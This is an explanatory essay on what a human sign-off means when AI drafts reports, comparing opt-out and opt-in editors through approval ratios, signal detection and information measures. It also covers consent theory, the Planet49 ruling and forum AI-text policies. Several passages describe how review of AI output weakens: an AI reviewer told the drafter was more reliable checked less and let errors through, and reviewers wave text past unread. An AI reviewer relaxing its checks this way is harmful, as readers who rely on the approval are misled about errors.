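# Does approval mean anything when AI-drafted text stays in unless a person deletes it?

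## Opt-out drafts, opt-in drafts and how to measure what an approval tells us

Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a piece of work. People who never saw the work rely on an engineer's signature on an inspection report or a physician's signature on a clinical note. AI systems now write the first draft of many such documents, so the person who signs may have written very little of the text. The value of the signature then depends partly on a software design choice that readers rarely hear about, which is whether the AI's text enters the document before the person approves it or only afterwards.

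Suppose an engineer inspects a footbridge and gives photographs and site notes to an AI system, which writes a report of 100 sentences. Ten of them are false. One puts a crack on the wrong girder, and another describes a seized bearing as free to move. The engineer goes through the draft, signs the report and sends it to the town that owns the bridge. An official there has to decide whether the bridge stays open. The official hasn't seen the bridge or how the report was drafted, and has to rely on only the text and the signature.

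In an opt-out draft, AI-written content becomes part of the final work unless the reviewer deletes or changes it. In this version of the software, the 100 sentences are already in the report when the engineer opens it. The engineer deletes or corrects what looks wrong, and the rest goes out. In an opt-in draft, the content stays out of the final work until the reviewer adds or accepts it. Here the sentences appear in a side panel, and the report stays empty until the engineer moves some of them across. Software can also use forced choice, which has no default, so the reviewer must accept or reject each item before moving on.

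The vocabulary comes from research on defaults, where organ donation is the standard example. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* recounts that fewer people become donors where they have to register than where they have to withdraw. This is an instance of the default effect, the tendency to end up with whichever option applies when one does nothing. *Nudging to donate organs* discusses forced choice under the name "mandated active choice", which obliges everyone to decide at some point in their lives, and acknowledges that the policy is coercive. For a bridge report, forced choice would require only a hundred clicks.

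### One editor with both arrangements

In 2026, LessWrong, a discussion site for long posts on reasoning and AI, released a new editor that allows both opt-out and opt-in drafts. Its announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, describes how an author can let an AI agent work on a post by sharing a link to the draft and choosing a permission level. With Edit permission, the agent inserts and rewrites text directly, and the changes appear live in the post. With Comment permission, the agent can only leave remarks and suggested edits, which the author accepts or rejects one by one.

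The agent, its model and the post can be identical under Edit and Comment permission, but the permission determines what happens to text the author never reviews. Under Edit permission, an author who tires halfway through and publishes also publishes the unread half, while under Comment permission the unread suggestions remain suggestions.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends the opt-in arrangement for professional writing because writers may otherwise take in text without noticing what they are adopting. In its design, the AI's words appear in light gray and join the draft only when the writer presses a key or button. The paper acknowledges that once the writer has accepted a suggestion, nothing in the finished document distinguishes it from the writer's own sentences. The town official therefore could not tell from the page how any given sentence got there.

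The distinction is also less clear in real tools. Many opt-in designs could include a button that adds all the text at once, so that one click replaces a hundred separate decisions. An opt-out tool can require a tick beside every paragraph. The two terms therefore describe only what happens to text that the reviewer leaves alone, not how closely the reviewer reads.

### Evidence of correctness and evidence of belief

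The official might want the engineer's signature as evidence that the sentences are correct, or as evidence that the engineer believes them. The second is closer to endorsement, which means that the engineer has considered the content and is prepared to assert it as their own claim. An engineer can endorse a sentence that turns out to be false, or sign a true one without having formed a view on it.

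Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have defined in writing what a reviewer's approval means. A reviewer who is content with a proposed change, or patch, may add a line beginning "Reviewed-by". According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, the line means that the person has carried out a technical review and believes the patch is worthwhile and free of known issues that would argue against it. The document calls the tag "a statement of opinion" and disclaims any guarantee that the code will work. A companion page, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents to add the separate "Signed-off-by" line, by which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. It makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole.

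Kernel maintainers argued over the distinction between belief and correctness on their mailing lists in May 2026, after an AI reviewing tool called Sashiko issued its own Reviewed-by tag. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that a tool cannot state an opinion, and treated the quality of its reviews as a lesser issue. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that Sashiko had found many real bugs in patches that human reviewers had already passed, and that Roeck now trusted its feedback more than theirs. Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80 to 90% of the tool's findings were false alarms, while Roeck estimated that the same share were correct. Agreeing on the figure would not have ended the dispute, because Roeck wanted evidence that the code was sound and Kozlowski wanted a person to vouch for it.

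The LessWrong announcement treats a post as a statement of what its author believes. In its example, a reader asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, and the author has to reply that they did not write the sentence and, on re-reading, are not that confident. On this view, a post can mislead readers about its author even if every sentence is true. The site therefore requires authors to put text that an AI wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block, even if the author edited it afterwards.

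Even an explicit click to accept is weak evidence that a writer believes the text. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study of people composing text with AI, writers accepted suggestions they agreed with broadly, or even only tangentially. They also mentioned that the sentences were polished and that judging a text is easier than producing one, and many saw a suggestion as a template they could change later. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) sorted the reasons people gave for accepting AI writing suggestions, and one recurring category was "vague endorsement without a specific rationale".

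A record of revisions can also hide reviewers' disagreement with the AI. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, using seeded errors, which are planted on purpose to measure how often reviewers catch them. Experts agreed much less with the seeded errors than with the system's correct outputs, yet they revised 21% of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The experts were revising their own ratings, so the experiment only partly resembles an opt-out draft. Still, someone who saw only the revisions would have learned almost nothing about what the experts thought of the AI's work.

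### The approval ratio

Correctness is the easier of the two to measure, because someone can check the text against the bridge. A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Wrong acceptance, which some papers call undercorrection, is letting faulty AI content through. Wrong rejection, or overcorrection, is deleting or changing sound AI content without need. In an opt-in draft, leaving out a sound sentence has the same effect on the final text as deleting it, but the reviewer may just have had no use for it.

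The approval ratio combines the two error rates into a single number:

approval ratio = (share of sound content that the reviewer approves) ÷ (share of faulty content that the reviewer approves)

The engineer approves a sentence by leaving it in an opt-out draft or adding it to an opt-in draft. If the engineer approves true and false sentences equally often, the ratio of the two approval rates is 1, and the official learns nothing from an approval about whether the sentence is true.

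Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the ratio its meaning. For a sentence that the engineer has approved,

P(true given approved) = P(approved given true) × P(true) ÷ P(approved)

P(false given approved) = P(approved given false) × P(false) ÷ P(approved)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(approved), which appears in both. What remains is a rule about odds, that is, the probability of true divided by the probability of false:

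odds after approval = odds before approval × approval ratio

The footbridge draft has 90 true sentences and 10 false ones, so before any review the odds that a sentence is true are 9 to 1. The examples below compare three ways of reviewing this draft. Their rates are invented, and the counts are averages over many such reports, so some include fractions of a sentence.

In case (a), a careful engineer works on an opt-out draft and keeps 98% of the true sentences and 60% of the false ones, deleting four false sentences and leaving six. The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.63. This raises the odds that a sentence is true from 9 to 14.7, so 93.6% of the final text is true.

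In case (b), the draft is opt-in, and the engineer adds 70% of the true sentences and 20% of the false ones. The ratio of these rates is 3.5, which raises the odds that an included sentence is true to 31.5, so 96.9% of the final text is true. But 27 true sentences never reach the town, perhaps including the one about the handrail.

In case (c) the draft is again opt-in, but the engineer glances at the panel, removes a couple of sentences and clicks "add all". They approve 98% of the true sentences and 95% of the false ones. The ratio is about 1.03, and the final text is 90.3% true, compared with 90% for the raw draft. The official reads a signed report that is practically the AI's unreviewed output, even though the software was opt-in.

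| | (a) careful, opt-out | (b) selective, opt-in | (c) "add all", opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentences in the final text (of 90) | 88.2 | 63 | 88.2 |
| False sentences in the final text (of 10) | 6 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Approval ratio | 1.63 | 3.5 | 1.03 |
| Share of the final text that is true | 93.6% | 96.9% | 90.3% |
| Information per draft sentence, in bits | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.002 |

Physicians use the same quantity to interpret diagnostic tests and call it the likelihood ratio. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, describe an eye scan for glaucoma whose positive result has a ratio of 20. A positive scan raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 2.5% to just over a third, which they consider far too low for a diagnosis. On the scale they reproduce, a ratio between 1 and 2 changes the likelihood minimally, 2 to 5 changes it slightly, and only a ratio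 above 10 makes a large and often conclusive change. By that standard, the careful opt-out engineer's approval is minimal evidence and the opt-in engineer's is small evidence. To reach 10 while keeping 98% of the true sentences, an engineer would have to let through fewer than one in ten of the false sentences.

People who depend on signatures already make rough estimates of this kind. In the dispute that Kozlowski began, Laurent Pinchart said that a maintainer knows how far to trust each reviewer. Some reviewers' tags mean the maintainer need not look at the patch at all, and others count for nothing. Another reply in the thread pointed out that when an AI reviewer responds only "LGTM" (looks good to me), the maintainer cannot tell how rigorous the review was. An objection is easier to assess because it names something the maintainer can check.

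We can adapt the ratio to belief by dividing how often text stays in when the signer would stand behind it by how often it stays in when the signer would not. To measure those rates, someone would have to question the engineer about each sentence after the signing, because inspecting the bridge would not show what the engineer believes.

### Being strict and being able to tell

Case (b) has the better ratio, but the figures suggest that its engineer is the worse judge of sentences. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that the ratio combines, sensitivity and the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, and the criterion as where the reviewer draws the line between them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses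 the same terms to describe how people monitor AI systems.

This model assumes that every sentence arouses some suspicion in the engineer, and that false sentences arouse more on average. The suspicion levels form two overlapping bell curves, one for true sentences and one for false, and the engineer rejects any sentence above a cut-off. If the curves have the same width, the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, can be calculated from the rejection rates. The distance is 1.8 for the opt-out engineer in (a), who rejects 40% of false sentences and 2% of true ones, and 1.4 for the opt-in engineer in (b), who rejects 80% and 30%. The opt-out engineer therefore tells true from false better but uses a very lenient cut-off. If that engineer became as strict as the opt-in engineer and rejected 30% of true sentences, they would also reject about 90% of false ones, and the approval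 ratio would rise from 1.6 to about 7.

So approving less can raise the ratio without any gain in judgment. Chen and colleagues observed a shift in the cut-off alone, though their reviewers were AI models and the result may not carry over to people. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some correct and some containing a seeded error. The researchers varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its own checking, and whether each customer review offered as evidence was labelled with the restaurant it described. The models caught nearly every error in all conditions. But as the assistant's account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Measured by accuracy alone, that model's judgment would appear to have worsened, when it had only become more suspicious. Labelling the reviews made these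 wrong rejections much rarer but did not eliminate them.

Comparing opt-in and opt-out tools therefore requires both rates. Many tools don't report even how much AI text their users accept, and a low acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether users judged the text carefully or were simply reluctant to accept it.

### How much information a review contains

The approval ratio covers only the sentences that the engineer approved and ignores what the official could learn from the others. Mutual information covers both. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains it in terms of surprise. The less probable an event is, the more surprising it is, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. Uncertainty is the average surprise one should expect on learning the truth, and mutual information is the average amount by which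 a test result reduces that uncertainty.

Put as a game, someone draws one of the 100 draft sentences at random and the official has to say whether it is true. Since nine in ten are true, the official starts with an uncertainty of 0.469 bits, a good deal less than a coin toss. Then the official learns what the engineer did with the sentence. For each verdict (approved or not) the formula is

information from the verdict = P(true given verdict) × log₂[P(true given verdict) ÷ P(true)] + P(false given verdict) × log₂[P(false given verdict) ÷ P(false)]

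and mutual information is the average over the verdicts, weighted by how often each occurs.

In case (a), learning that the engineer kept a sentence raises its chance of being true from 90% to 93.6%, which gives the official 0.012 bits of information. Learning that the engineer deleted it raises its chance of being false from 10% to 69%, which gives 1.44 bits, more than a hundred times as much. Only 5.8 in every 100 sentences are deleted, but deletions supply 0.084 of the total of 0.095 bits. The total is about a fifth of the official's initial uncertainty. Benish calculates that a common blood test for clots in the leg veins removed a slightly smaller share in one group of patients, 0.125 of 0.680 bits.

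The opt-in engineer's choices in case (b) provide 0.069 bits of information, split almost evenly between the sentences added (0.033) and those left out (0.035). Although adding is the deliberate act, additions don't dominate here because the engineer adds 65 sentences out of 100. If the engineer added only 10% of the true sentences and 1% of the false ones, additions would provide about 94% of the information, though the total would be tiny. Additions in (b) still provide three times as much information as approvals in (a). The "add all" engineer's choices in case (c) provide 0.002 bits, nearly all from the two or so sentences left out.

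These totals apply only to someone who can see the whole draft and every decision to keep or delete a sentence. The town official sees only the final text. Unless the software records deletions and passes that record on, the 0.084 bits in case (a) don't reach the official, who gets only 0.012 bits for each sentence in the report. In case (b), the official gets 0.051 bits for each sentence.

Which design is better therefore depends on the measure. Case (a) provides more information in total and loses fewer than two true sentences, while case (b) gives cleaner text. Moving from (a) to (b) removes four false sentences but loses about 25 true ones, which is worthwhile only if a false sentence does more than six times the harm of a missing true one. That is easily the case for a sentence about a seized bearing, but not for one about the color of the handrail. Measuring information in bits can't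 determine whether the change is worthwhile because, as Benish notes, information theory ignores what the possible states mean or are worth. The figures also depend on how the engineer behaves, not on the design itself. An opt-out engineer who deleted 30% of the true sentences and 80% of the false ones would match case (b) in every respect. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do behave differently under the two designs.

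### What approval adds when errors are rare

Suppose the AI system improves until only one sentence in 100 is false, while the engineer in case (a) still keeps 98% of true sentences and 60% of false ones. The approval ratio is still 1.6. Approval now raises the odds that a sentence is true from 99 to about 162, which takes the share of true sentences from 99% to 99.4%. That is a gain of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 3.6 from the same review of the poorer draft. The information from the review falls from 0.095 bits to about 0.0125. Even a perfect reviewer could now supply only 0.081 bits, the whole of the official's initial uncertainty, which is less than the careful engineer supplied on the poorer draft.

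Deletions become less accurate. The engineer still deletes about two true sentences per report, but now deletes a false one in only two reports out of five. About 83% of the deletions now remove true sentences, compared with 31% before.

All this assumes that the engineer goes on reading with the same care. Parikh and colleagues can treat a scanner's likelihood ratio as unaffected by how common the disease is, since a scanner does not slacken when it has seen nothing but healthy eyes. A reviewer may. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI draft for as long as the checking pays for itself. Every minute of searching has the same chance of turning up a defect that is there, a defect found costs some time to repair, and a defect missed costs someone far more time later. Below a certain error rate, the worker does best not to check at all. The threshold is the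 average time it takes to find a defect, divided by the difference between the cost of missing one and the cost of repairing it. With 5 minutes to find a defect, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escaped, it comes to 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85% of drafts. (The error rate in this model counts whole drafts that contain a defect, so one cannot set it beside the one false sentence in 100.)

When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a worker in the model who estimates that rate correctly checks just enough for defects to escape in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI gets 2% of drafts wrong or 10%. The model's worker never rejects a sound draft, so the approval ratio equals the error rate divided by the threshold. The ratio is about 12 when 10% of drafts are defective, 2.4 when 2% are, and 1 at the threshold, where the worker signs without reading. About 99% of approved drafts are sound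 in all three cases, but as the AI improves, less of that quality comes from the worker's checking.

It is reasonable for this worker to sign without reading, since a very good draft has too few errors to justify searching for them. This becomes a problem when the reviewer thinks the draft is better than it is. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told that the drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment had no human participants, so it shows how overrating a draft can let errors through but doesn't measure how strong the effect is in people.

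Rare errors also make the ratio harder to measure. Estimating the share of false sentences the footbridge engineer lets through, to within ten percentage points, requires watching the engineer deal with about 90 of them. That takes nine reports at ten false sentences per report, and 90 reports at one per report. Certifying that the drafts need no checking is no easier. In Lijo's example, one would have to audit 352 drafts without finding a single defect to establish, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the threshold. Seeded errors get round the shortage, provided they are about as hard to spot as the AI system's own mistakes. Easier ones, such as misspelt street names, would make the engineer look better at catching errors than they are.

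## The view that leaving text in place is not endorsing it

The town official will rarely have seeded-error results for the engineer who signed the footbridge report. The official is left with a general question, which is what it means when a person leaves AI-written text where it is. One answer is that it means very little. At its strongest, the argument for that answer runs:

1. A sign-off is worth having only if it reports the signer's judgment of the content.
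2. A sentence can survive an opt-out review because the signer judged it sound. It can also survive because the signer did not look at it, did not care about it or did not want the work of changing it.
3. An outsider cannot tell which of these happened.
4. So a sentence's survival is weak evidence that the signer judged it sound.

The first premise is too strong. A signature also lets the town know whom to hold responsible if the bridge fails, even if the engineer never read the report. Being responsible may also lead the engineer to judge what the report says, since an engineer who would be blamed for a false sentence has a reason to look for it. But the premise is about right for an official who has to decide this afternoon whether people may cross the bridge, because knowing whom to blame later is little help with that decision.

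### Words as testimony

The fullest defence of the first premise is TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a LessWrong essay published under a username. (An LLM, or large language model, is a kind of AI system that writes text.) TsviBT argues that readers want access to the thinking that produced the words. Someone who asserts something also vouches that they have good reason to believe it and will answer questions about it. Readers keep rough track of how reliable each person is on each subject, and they trace claims back to their origin. Suppose David wants to ostracize Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has only one witness. The town could likewise mistake two engineers for independent witnesses when each had signed a draft from the same AI system.

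On this account, AI text has no such thinking behind it, so nobody should share it as though a person had written it. Several commenters disputed that AI lacks such thinking, and one pointed to a model that had written code and corrected itself during a science task. But the argument does not depend on that claim. TsviBT adds that even if AI systems have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who publishes it.

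The argument applies to some sentences far more than to others, as a commenter on the essay showed with two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and it would be just as valuable if an AI had produced it. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes, and it would be worthless if an AI had made it up. A bridge report contains both kinds of sentence. Another engineer can redo a load calculation from the page, but "the bearing did not move when I pushed it" is true only if somebody pushed it.

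TsviBT also concedes that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the AI's text. Thinking about a text can even improve it without changing a word, provided the person would have changed it on finding a fault. So an untouched sentence in an opt-out draft can reflect judgment, but only if the reviewer was ready to change it, and readers can't tell from the page whether that was so.

### LessWrong's rule for AI text

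In March 2026 LessWrong's moderators based a policy on this essay and published it with *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The policy required only a weaker premise, that someone other than the author produced the text. The moderators' earlier rule had asked authors to spend at least a minute per 50 words, leave out anything they had not verified, and avoid stereotypical AI-assistant style. In practice the style clause amounted to a ban, which the moderators enforced unevenly.

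The new rule requires "LLM output" to go in labelled blocks, and what counts as LLM output depends mostly on where the words came from. The rule exempts code, human writing that an LLM edited lightly, and human writing based on facts and arguments the author found with an LLM's help. The last exemption doesn't apply if the author borrows the LLM's language, though a moderator explained that this meant whole phrases, not single terms.

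A moderator said the policy requires marked blocks, rather than a simpler note at the top of the post, to ensure that writing on the site remains testimony. Authors there often report inner experiences, such as being surprised by a result. If an LLM invented some of those reports, readers couldn't identify them from a label calling the post half AI-written, and the moderator thought that editing seldom repairs the damage. Another moderator worried less about false "I" statements than about breaking the implied promise that each sentence is worth reading.

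The policy's concern about LLM editing is more relevant to sign-off than its concern about drafting. An LLM asked to polish a text often rephrases, adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning. The announcement calls many of these changes "unendorsed" and says authors miss them because typical LLM prose doesn't hold their attention. Suppose the engineer's own notes read "the crack has grown since the last inspection", and the polished version reads "the crack may have grown". The engineer could easily miss the change, because the sentence is still about the right crack and still sounds like something they would write.

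### How a sentence survives a reading

The second premise lists three bad reasons why text stays in. A fourth may be more common among conscientious people, who can look, care and be willing to work, and still pass a sentence they would never have written. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel on the difference between "nodding along" with a text and producing one. Schwitzgebel argues that once words are on the page, a reader easily accepts an approximate word. Experts also don't know everything they respond to when they choose their own words, so they cannot check whether a draft has missed it.

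*Don't Let LLMs Write for You* describes an AI-written abstract that its author skimmed and then rewrote from scratch. The author noticed only while rewriting that the AI had included needless material and emphasized unimportant points. Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked an AI model for a short paragraph on the smuggling of AI chips, a subject he knows well. He found it perhaps quite reasonable on the whole, but then went through it phrase by phrase and listed eight faults. For example, the paragraph called the chips compact, although smugglers usually move whole servers, and generally relabel them instead of hiding them. Grunewald thought he would have missed most of the eight if he hadn't known the subject. These are two people's reports on their own reading, so they show that readers can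 miss such faults at first but not how often this happens.

Grunewald objects to AI drafting even when a person edits the result afterwards. He accepts AI line edits, and AI rewrites that make a passage clearer or tighter, as long as a human deliberately accepts or rejects every edit. So he would allow AI changes to a person's own text under opt-in or forced choice, but wouldn't allow AI to write a substantive first draft under any arrangement.

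Schwitzgebel's argument also relies on the claim that human experts think better than LLMs, which one commenter at Daily Nous called open to challenge. Where that claim is false, the fact that an expert chose the words is weaker evidence that they are true, but it is still some evidence of what the expert believes.

Most of the bad reasons for keeping text also apply to opt-in drafts. The interviews with writers showed that people accept suggestions they only loosely agree with, and an engineer can add a sentence from the side panel without caring much about it. But an engineer who adds sentences one at a time has at least noticed that each one exists, while an engineer can leave default text in place without looking at it.

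### What an outsider can find out

The obvious remedy is to ask signers to state that they stand behind the text, which the Effective Altruism Forum tried. In May, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. By July, the moderators had seen many low-effort AI posts that opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. They dropped the requirement and now label posts automatically, using software that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. Readers can't learn from these labels whether anyone considered the text carefully before publishing it.

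LessWrong's moderators faced the same difficulty when an author who disliked their policy offered to declare that he stood by a piece as much as if he had written it himself. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Established members misjudged this less often than newcomers, but still too often. If that is right, the third premise understates the problem, because the signer may not know whether he stands by the text either.

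In another respect the premise goes too far, because an outsider who can do more than read the text can learn a good deal. TsviBT wants to be able to ask for examples, definitions and the possibilities a writer considered and discarded. An official who phones the engineer and asks how they know that the bearing moves will probably find out within a minute whether the engineer ever considered the sentence. The premise does hold for someone who has only the signed file, which is the position of most people who rely on signatures.

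### How weak the evidence is

A little arithmetic shows how much of the argument's conclusion follows from unread sentences alone. Suppose the engineer judges only a share *r* of the draft's sentences, picked at random. Of those, they approve 96% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. In an opt-out draft the sentences they never judge stay in, so

approval ratio (opt-out) = (0.96*r* + 1 − *r*) ÷ (0.20*r* + 1 − *r*)

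In an opt-in draft the unjudged sentences stay out. The share *r* then appears in both halves of the fraction and cancels:

approval ratio (opt-in) = 0.96*r* ÷ 0.20*r* = 4.8

| Share of sentences judged | Ratio, opt-out | Ratio, opt-in | True sentences in the report (of 90), opt-out | True sentences in the report (of 90), opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| 50% | 1.63 | 4.8 | 88.2 | 43.2 |
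| 25% | 1.24 | 4.8 | 89.1 | 21.6 |

The middle row matches the careful opt-out engineer from the earlier example, who kept 98% of the true sentences and 60% of the false ones. Those figures could come from someone who read the whole report leniently, or from someone who read half of it critically and skipped the rest. The official can't tell from the signed report which of these happened.

This is the best case for the view, and it assumes that the engineer judges equally well under both designs and doesn't click "add all". Even so, the opt-out ratio stays above 1 as long as the engineer judges some of the sentences, so survival is still weak evidence. The opt-in engineer who skips half the draft gets a better ratio but loses half of the true sentences.

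### When silence counts as consent

Political philosophers have long argued over what a person's silence can commit them to, because most citizens never expressly agree to obey their government. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, starts with the example of a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. Simmons holds that the members have tacitly consented, but only if five conditions are met. Most of these conditions rule out some other explanation of the silence, which an outsider cannot do with an opt-out draft, according to the second and third premises.

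The members must be awake and know that their consent is called for. The footbridge engineer knows that the report as a whole awaits approval, but may not know that the 83rd sentence does too. The engineer is less likely to know this if the tool rewrites text while they work elsewhere in the document.

People also need reasonable time to object and must know how to do it. At LessWrong's old minimum of a minute per 50 words, a 2,000-word report takes at least 40 minutes. An employer who allows only ten minutes has not given the engineer time to object to most of it. Simmons's next condition, that people know when the time for objecting ends, is the easiest to meet because the engineer chooses when to sign.

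Dissent must also be reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board whose traditions let members object only by doing a perfect back handspring. Deleting a sentence takes a keystroke, but if the report needs a sentence about that bearing, writing a true one could mean driving back to the bridge. The difficulty of dissenting therefore varies from sentence to sentence.

Finally, dissent must not seriously harm the objector. Simmons's chairman would break this condition by having objectors dismissed and imprisoned, but not by making them nervous or leaving them without a lift to the station. By that standard, a dislike of extra work doesn't excuse the engineer, but a trainee who would lose their job for holding up a report is in a different position. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, criticizes the usual account of what we can infer from silence for describing an ideal world and leaving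 out people whom society systematically marginalizes.

An unhurried review of a one-page draft would meet all five conditions. A review of a long draft at the end of a working day is likely to fail the awareness and time conditions, and sometimes the ease condition.

Passing the test would still not give the official what they need. Simmons asks when silence binds a person, and Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, quotes him as calling an attitude of approval "completely irrelevant" to that question. A board member who keeps quiet only to avoid standing out has still consented. Edward goes further than Simmons and argues that a member who daydreams through the announcement has also consented, because they were responsible for paying attention. *Consent ain't anything* (2016) defends a still more generous rule and applies it to organ donation. Under this rule, the absence of dissent is enough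 where people are properly informed and have real access to dissent. An engineer who skims a report might well be bound by it on either account. But the daydreamer's silence would not be evidence that Tuesday was a convenient day.

### The pre-ticked box

European data protection law has dealt with a design very like an opt-out draft. In 2013 Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a lottery on a German website. The entry form included a pre-ticked box agreeing to let the company place cookies, small files that would track the entrant's browsing for advertisers. A German consumer federation sued. An appeal court in Frankfurt found the box acceptable because users would realize they could untick it and the text was clear enough.

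In *Planet49* (2019), the European Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not valid consent to cookies. The law required an unambiguous "indication" of the user's wishes, and the judges held that only active behaviour could supply one. They also reasoned that nobody can establish objectively whether a person who left the tick in place meant to consent, since that person may not have read the text or even noticed the box. The rule's history supported this reading, because in 2009 legislators had replaced a mere right to refuse cookies with a requirement of consent. The preamble to the newer General Data Protection Regulation explicitly states that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not consent.

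Planet49 also argued that users had acted, because they had pressed the button to enter the lottery. The judges replied that consent must be specific, and that a click for one purpose does not cover another. Someone could object in the same way to a single signature below a hundred sentences. But the reasoning only partly applies there, because a signature on a report is about the sentences above it, while a lottery entry isn't about cookies.

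The analogy is even weaker on who should have read the text. A website visitor has no duty to read the company's text, but the town pays the engineer to read the report and the engineer's profession expects it, so text left in place is more likely to have been read. Requiring active consent also protects the visitor from the company that ticked the box in advance, while a sign-off protects the town. A rule that cancelled an engineer's approval because they had not read the report would give careless engineers an excuse.

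The judges also had an easier question to answer than the official does. To reject the box, they only needed to find that a user might not have seen it. The official needs to know how often reviewers leave in sentences they haven't considered, and a court ruling about what is possible doesn't show how often it happens.

### Text that other people drafted

The numbered argument does not refer to AI, as critics have noticed. One commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* wrote that nearly the same would apply to a human ghostwriter hired to expand a rough draft. Dawn Drescher, replying to Tremlett and Francis, pointed out that busy senior researchers often talk an idea through with junior ones, who then write it up, and saw no reason to treat an AI ghostwriter differently. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* reports a broader objection from Daniel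 Kodsi, who edits a philosophy magazine. Kodsi argues that writers have always relied on editors, friends, templates and stock phrases, and that AI is one more support of that kind.

Much of this is correct. If the engineer leaves in a paragraph from last year's report because it was already in the template, its presence is no better evidence of judgment than that of an AI sentence. LessWrong's version of the premise, that someone else produced the text, also applies to ghostwriting. People who hold the view should accept that many signatures were weaker evidence of judgment than readers supposed long before AI could draft a report.

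But a human drafter, unlike a template, can understand the subject, as Drescher's junior researchers do well. If a junior colleague who had stood under the footbridge wrote the report and the senior engineer signed it unread, the words would still have been chosen by someone who had seen the bearing, and the official could call that person. The junior might also have left a gap or admitted being unsure where an LLM would have produced a smooth sentence. TsviBT reports that LLMs routinely do this in reproductive biology, the field where he had tried them. With the AI draft, the engineer's notes and photographs are the only first-hand evidence that went into the report. If the engineer then signs without reading, no one who saw the bearing has confirmed that the AI interpreted them correctly.

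The commenter who brought up ghostwriting also thought it had never been much of a problem because ghostwriters are expensive. Few people could afford to sign large amounts of text they had neither written nor read, and AI drafting has removed that limit.

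## The view that deleting what one rejects is enough

Many people who sign text they didn't write would deny that their signature is weak evidence of what they believe. They would say that a competent engineer reads the draft, cuts what they don't believe and signs the rest. Because the engineer could have removed any sentence, they would argue, the engineer endorses the remaining ones as fully as an author would.

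People who hold this view think that who wrote the first draft is a poor guide to who did the thinking. A commenter on the EA Forum (2026) policy pointed out that someone can defer to an AI system's mistaken research and write it up in their own words, while someone else can check all the research and reasoning and then rework AI wording many times. A rule about drafting applies only to the second person, who checked the research.

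LessWrong held something close to this view in 2025, when its policy let established members use AI as a writing assistant if they vouched for everything in the result. First-time writers couldn't use AI text at all, so the moderators trusted only people whose work they had already seen.

### Nanda's standard

Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, often dictates a rough draft and gives the recording to Google's Gemini model, along with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to keep his voice. He then edits the result until he is happy with it. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, he objected that the new rule seemed to require labels on several of his popular posts. He suggested that authors could instead say they stood by a piece "as much as if I'd written it myself". He added that most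 of the phrasing was his own and that he would "cut anything the LLM added that I considered false testimony".

One respondent didn't trust people to make this judgment, especially as LLMs become more persuasive, and complained of new users who make the same declaration above poor AI text. Nanda asked why the policy mattered if the site didn't trust its users, since it would need some other way to judge quality anyway. That is a fair point about dishonest authors, who can omit a label as easily as they can make a false declaration, but a weaker reply to the moderator who worried that honest authors, including experienced ones, misjudge what they stand behind. As a compromise, that moderator suggested that authors could skip the labels if they asked the site's staff for a second opinion before publishing.

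Another commenter in the thread seems to have made an honest misjudgment. They were two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, which they had dictated and then had an AI model clean up, and they hadn't noticed the model adding or omitting anything against their wishes. Later they reported that the texts were almost useless and that they were rewriting everything by hand. Because they already understood the points, they hadn't seen that the drafts would lose other readers. They blamed their own dictation more than the AI, so the problem was unclear text rather than false sentences they had missed. But they had been ready to publish text that they later replaced almost sentence by sentence.

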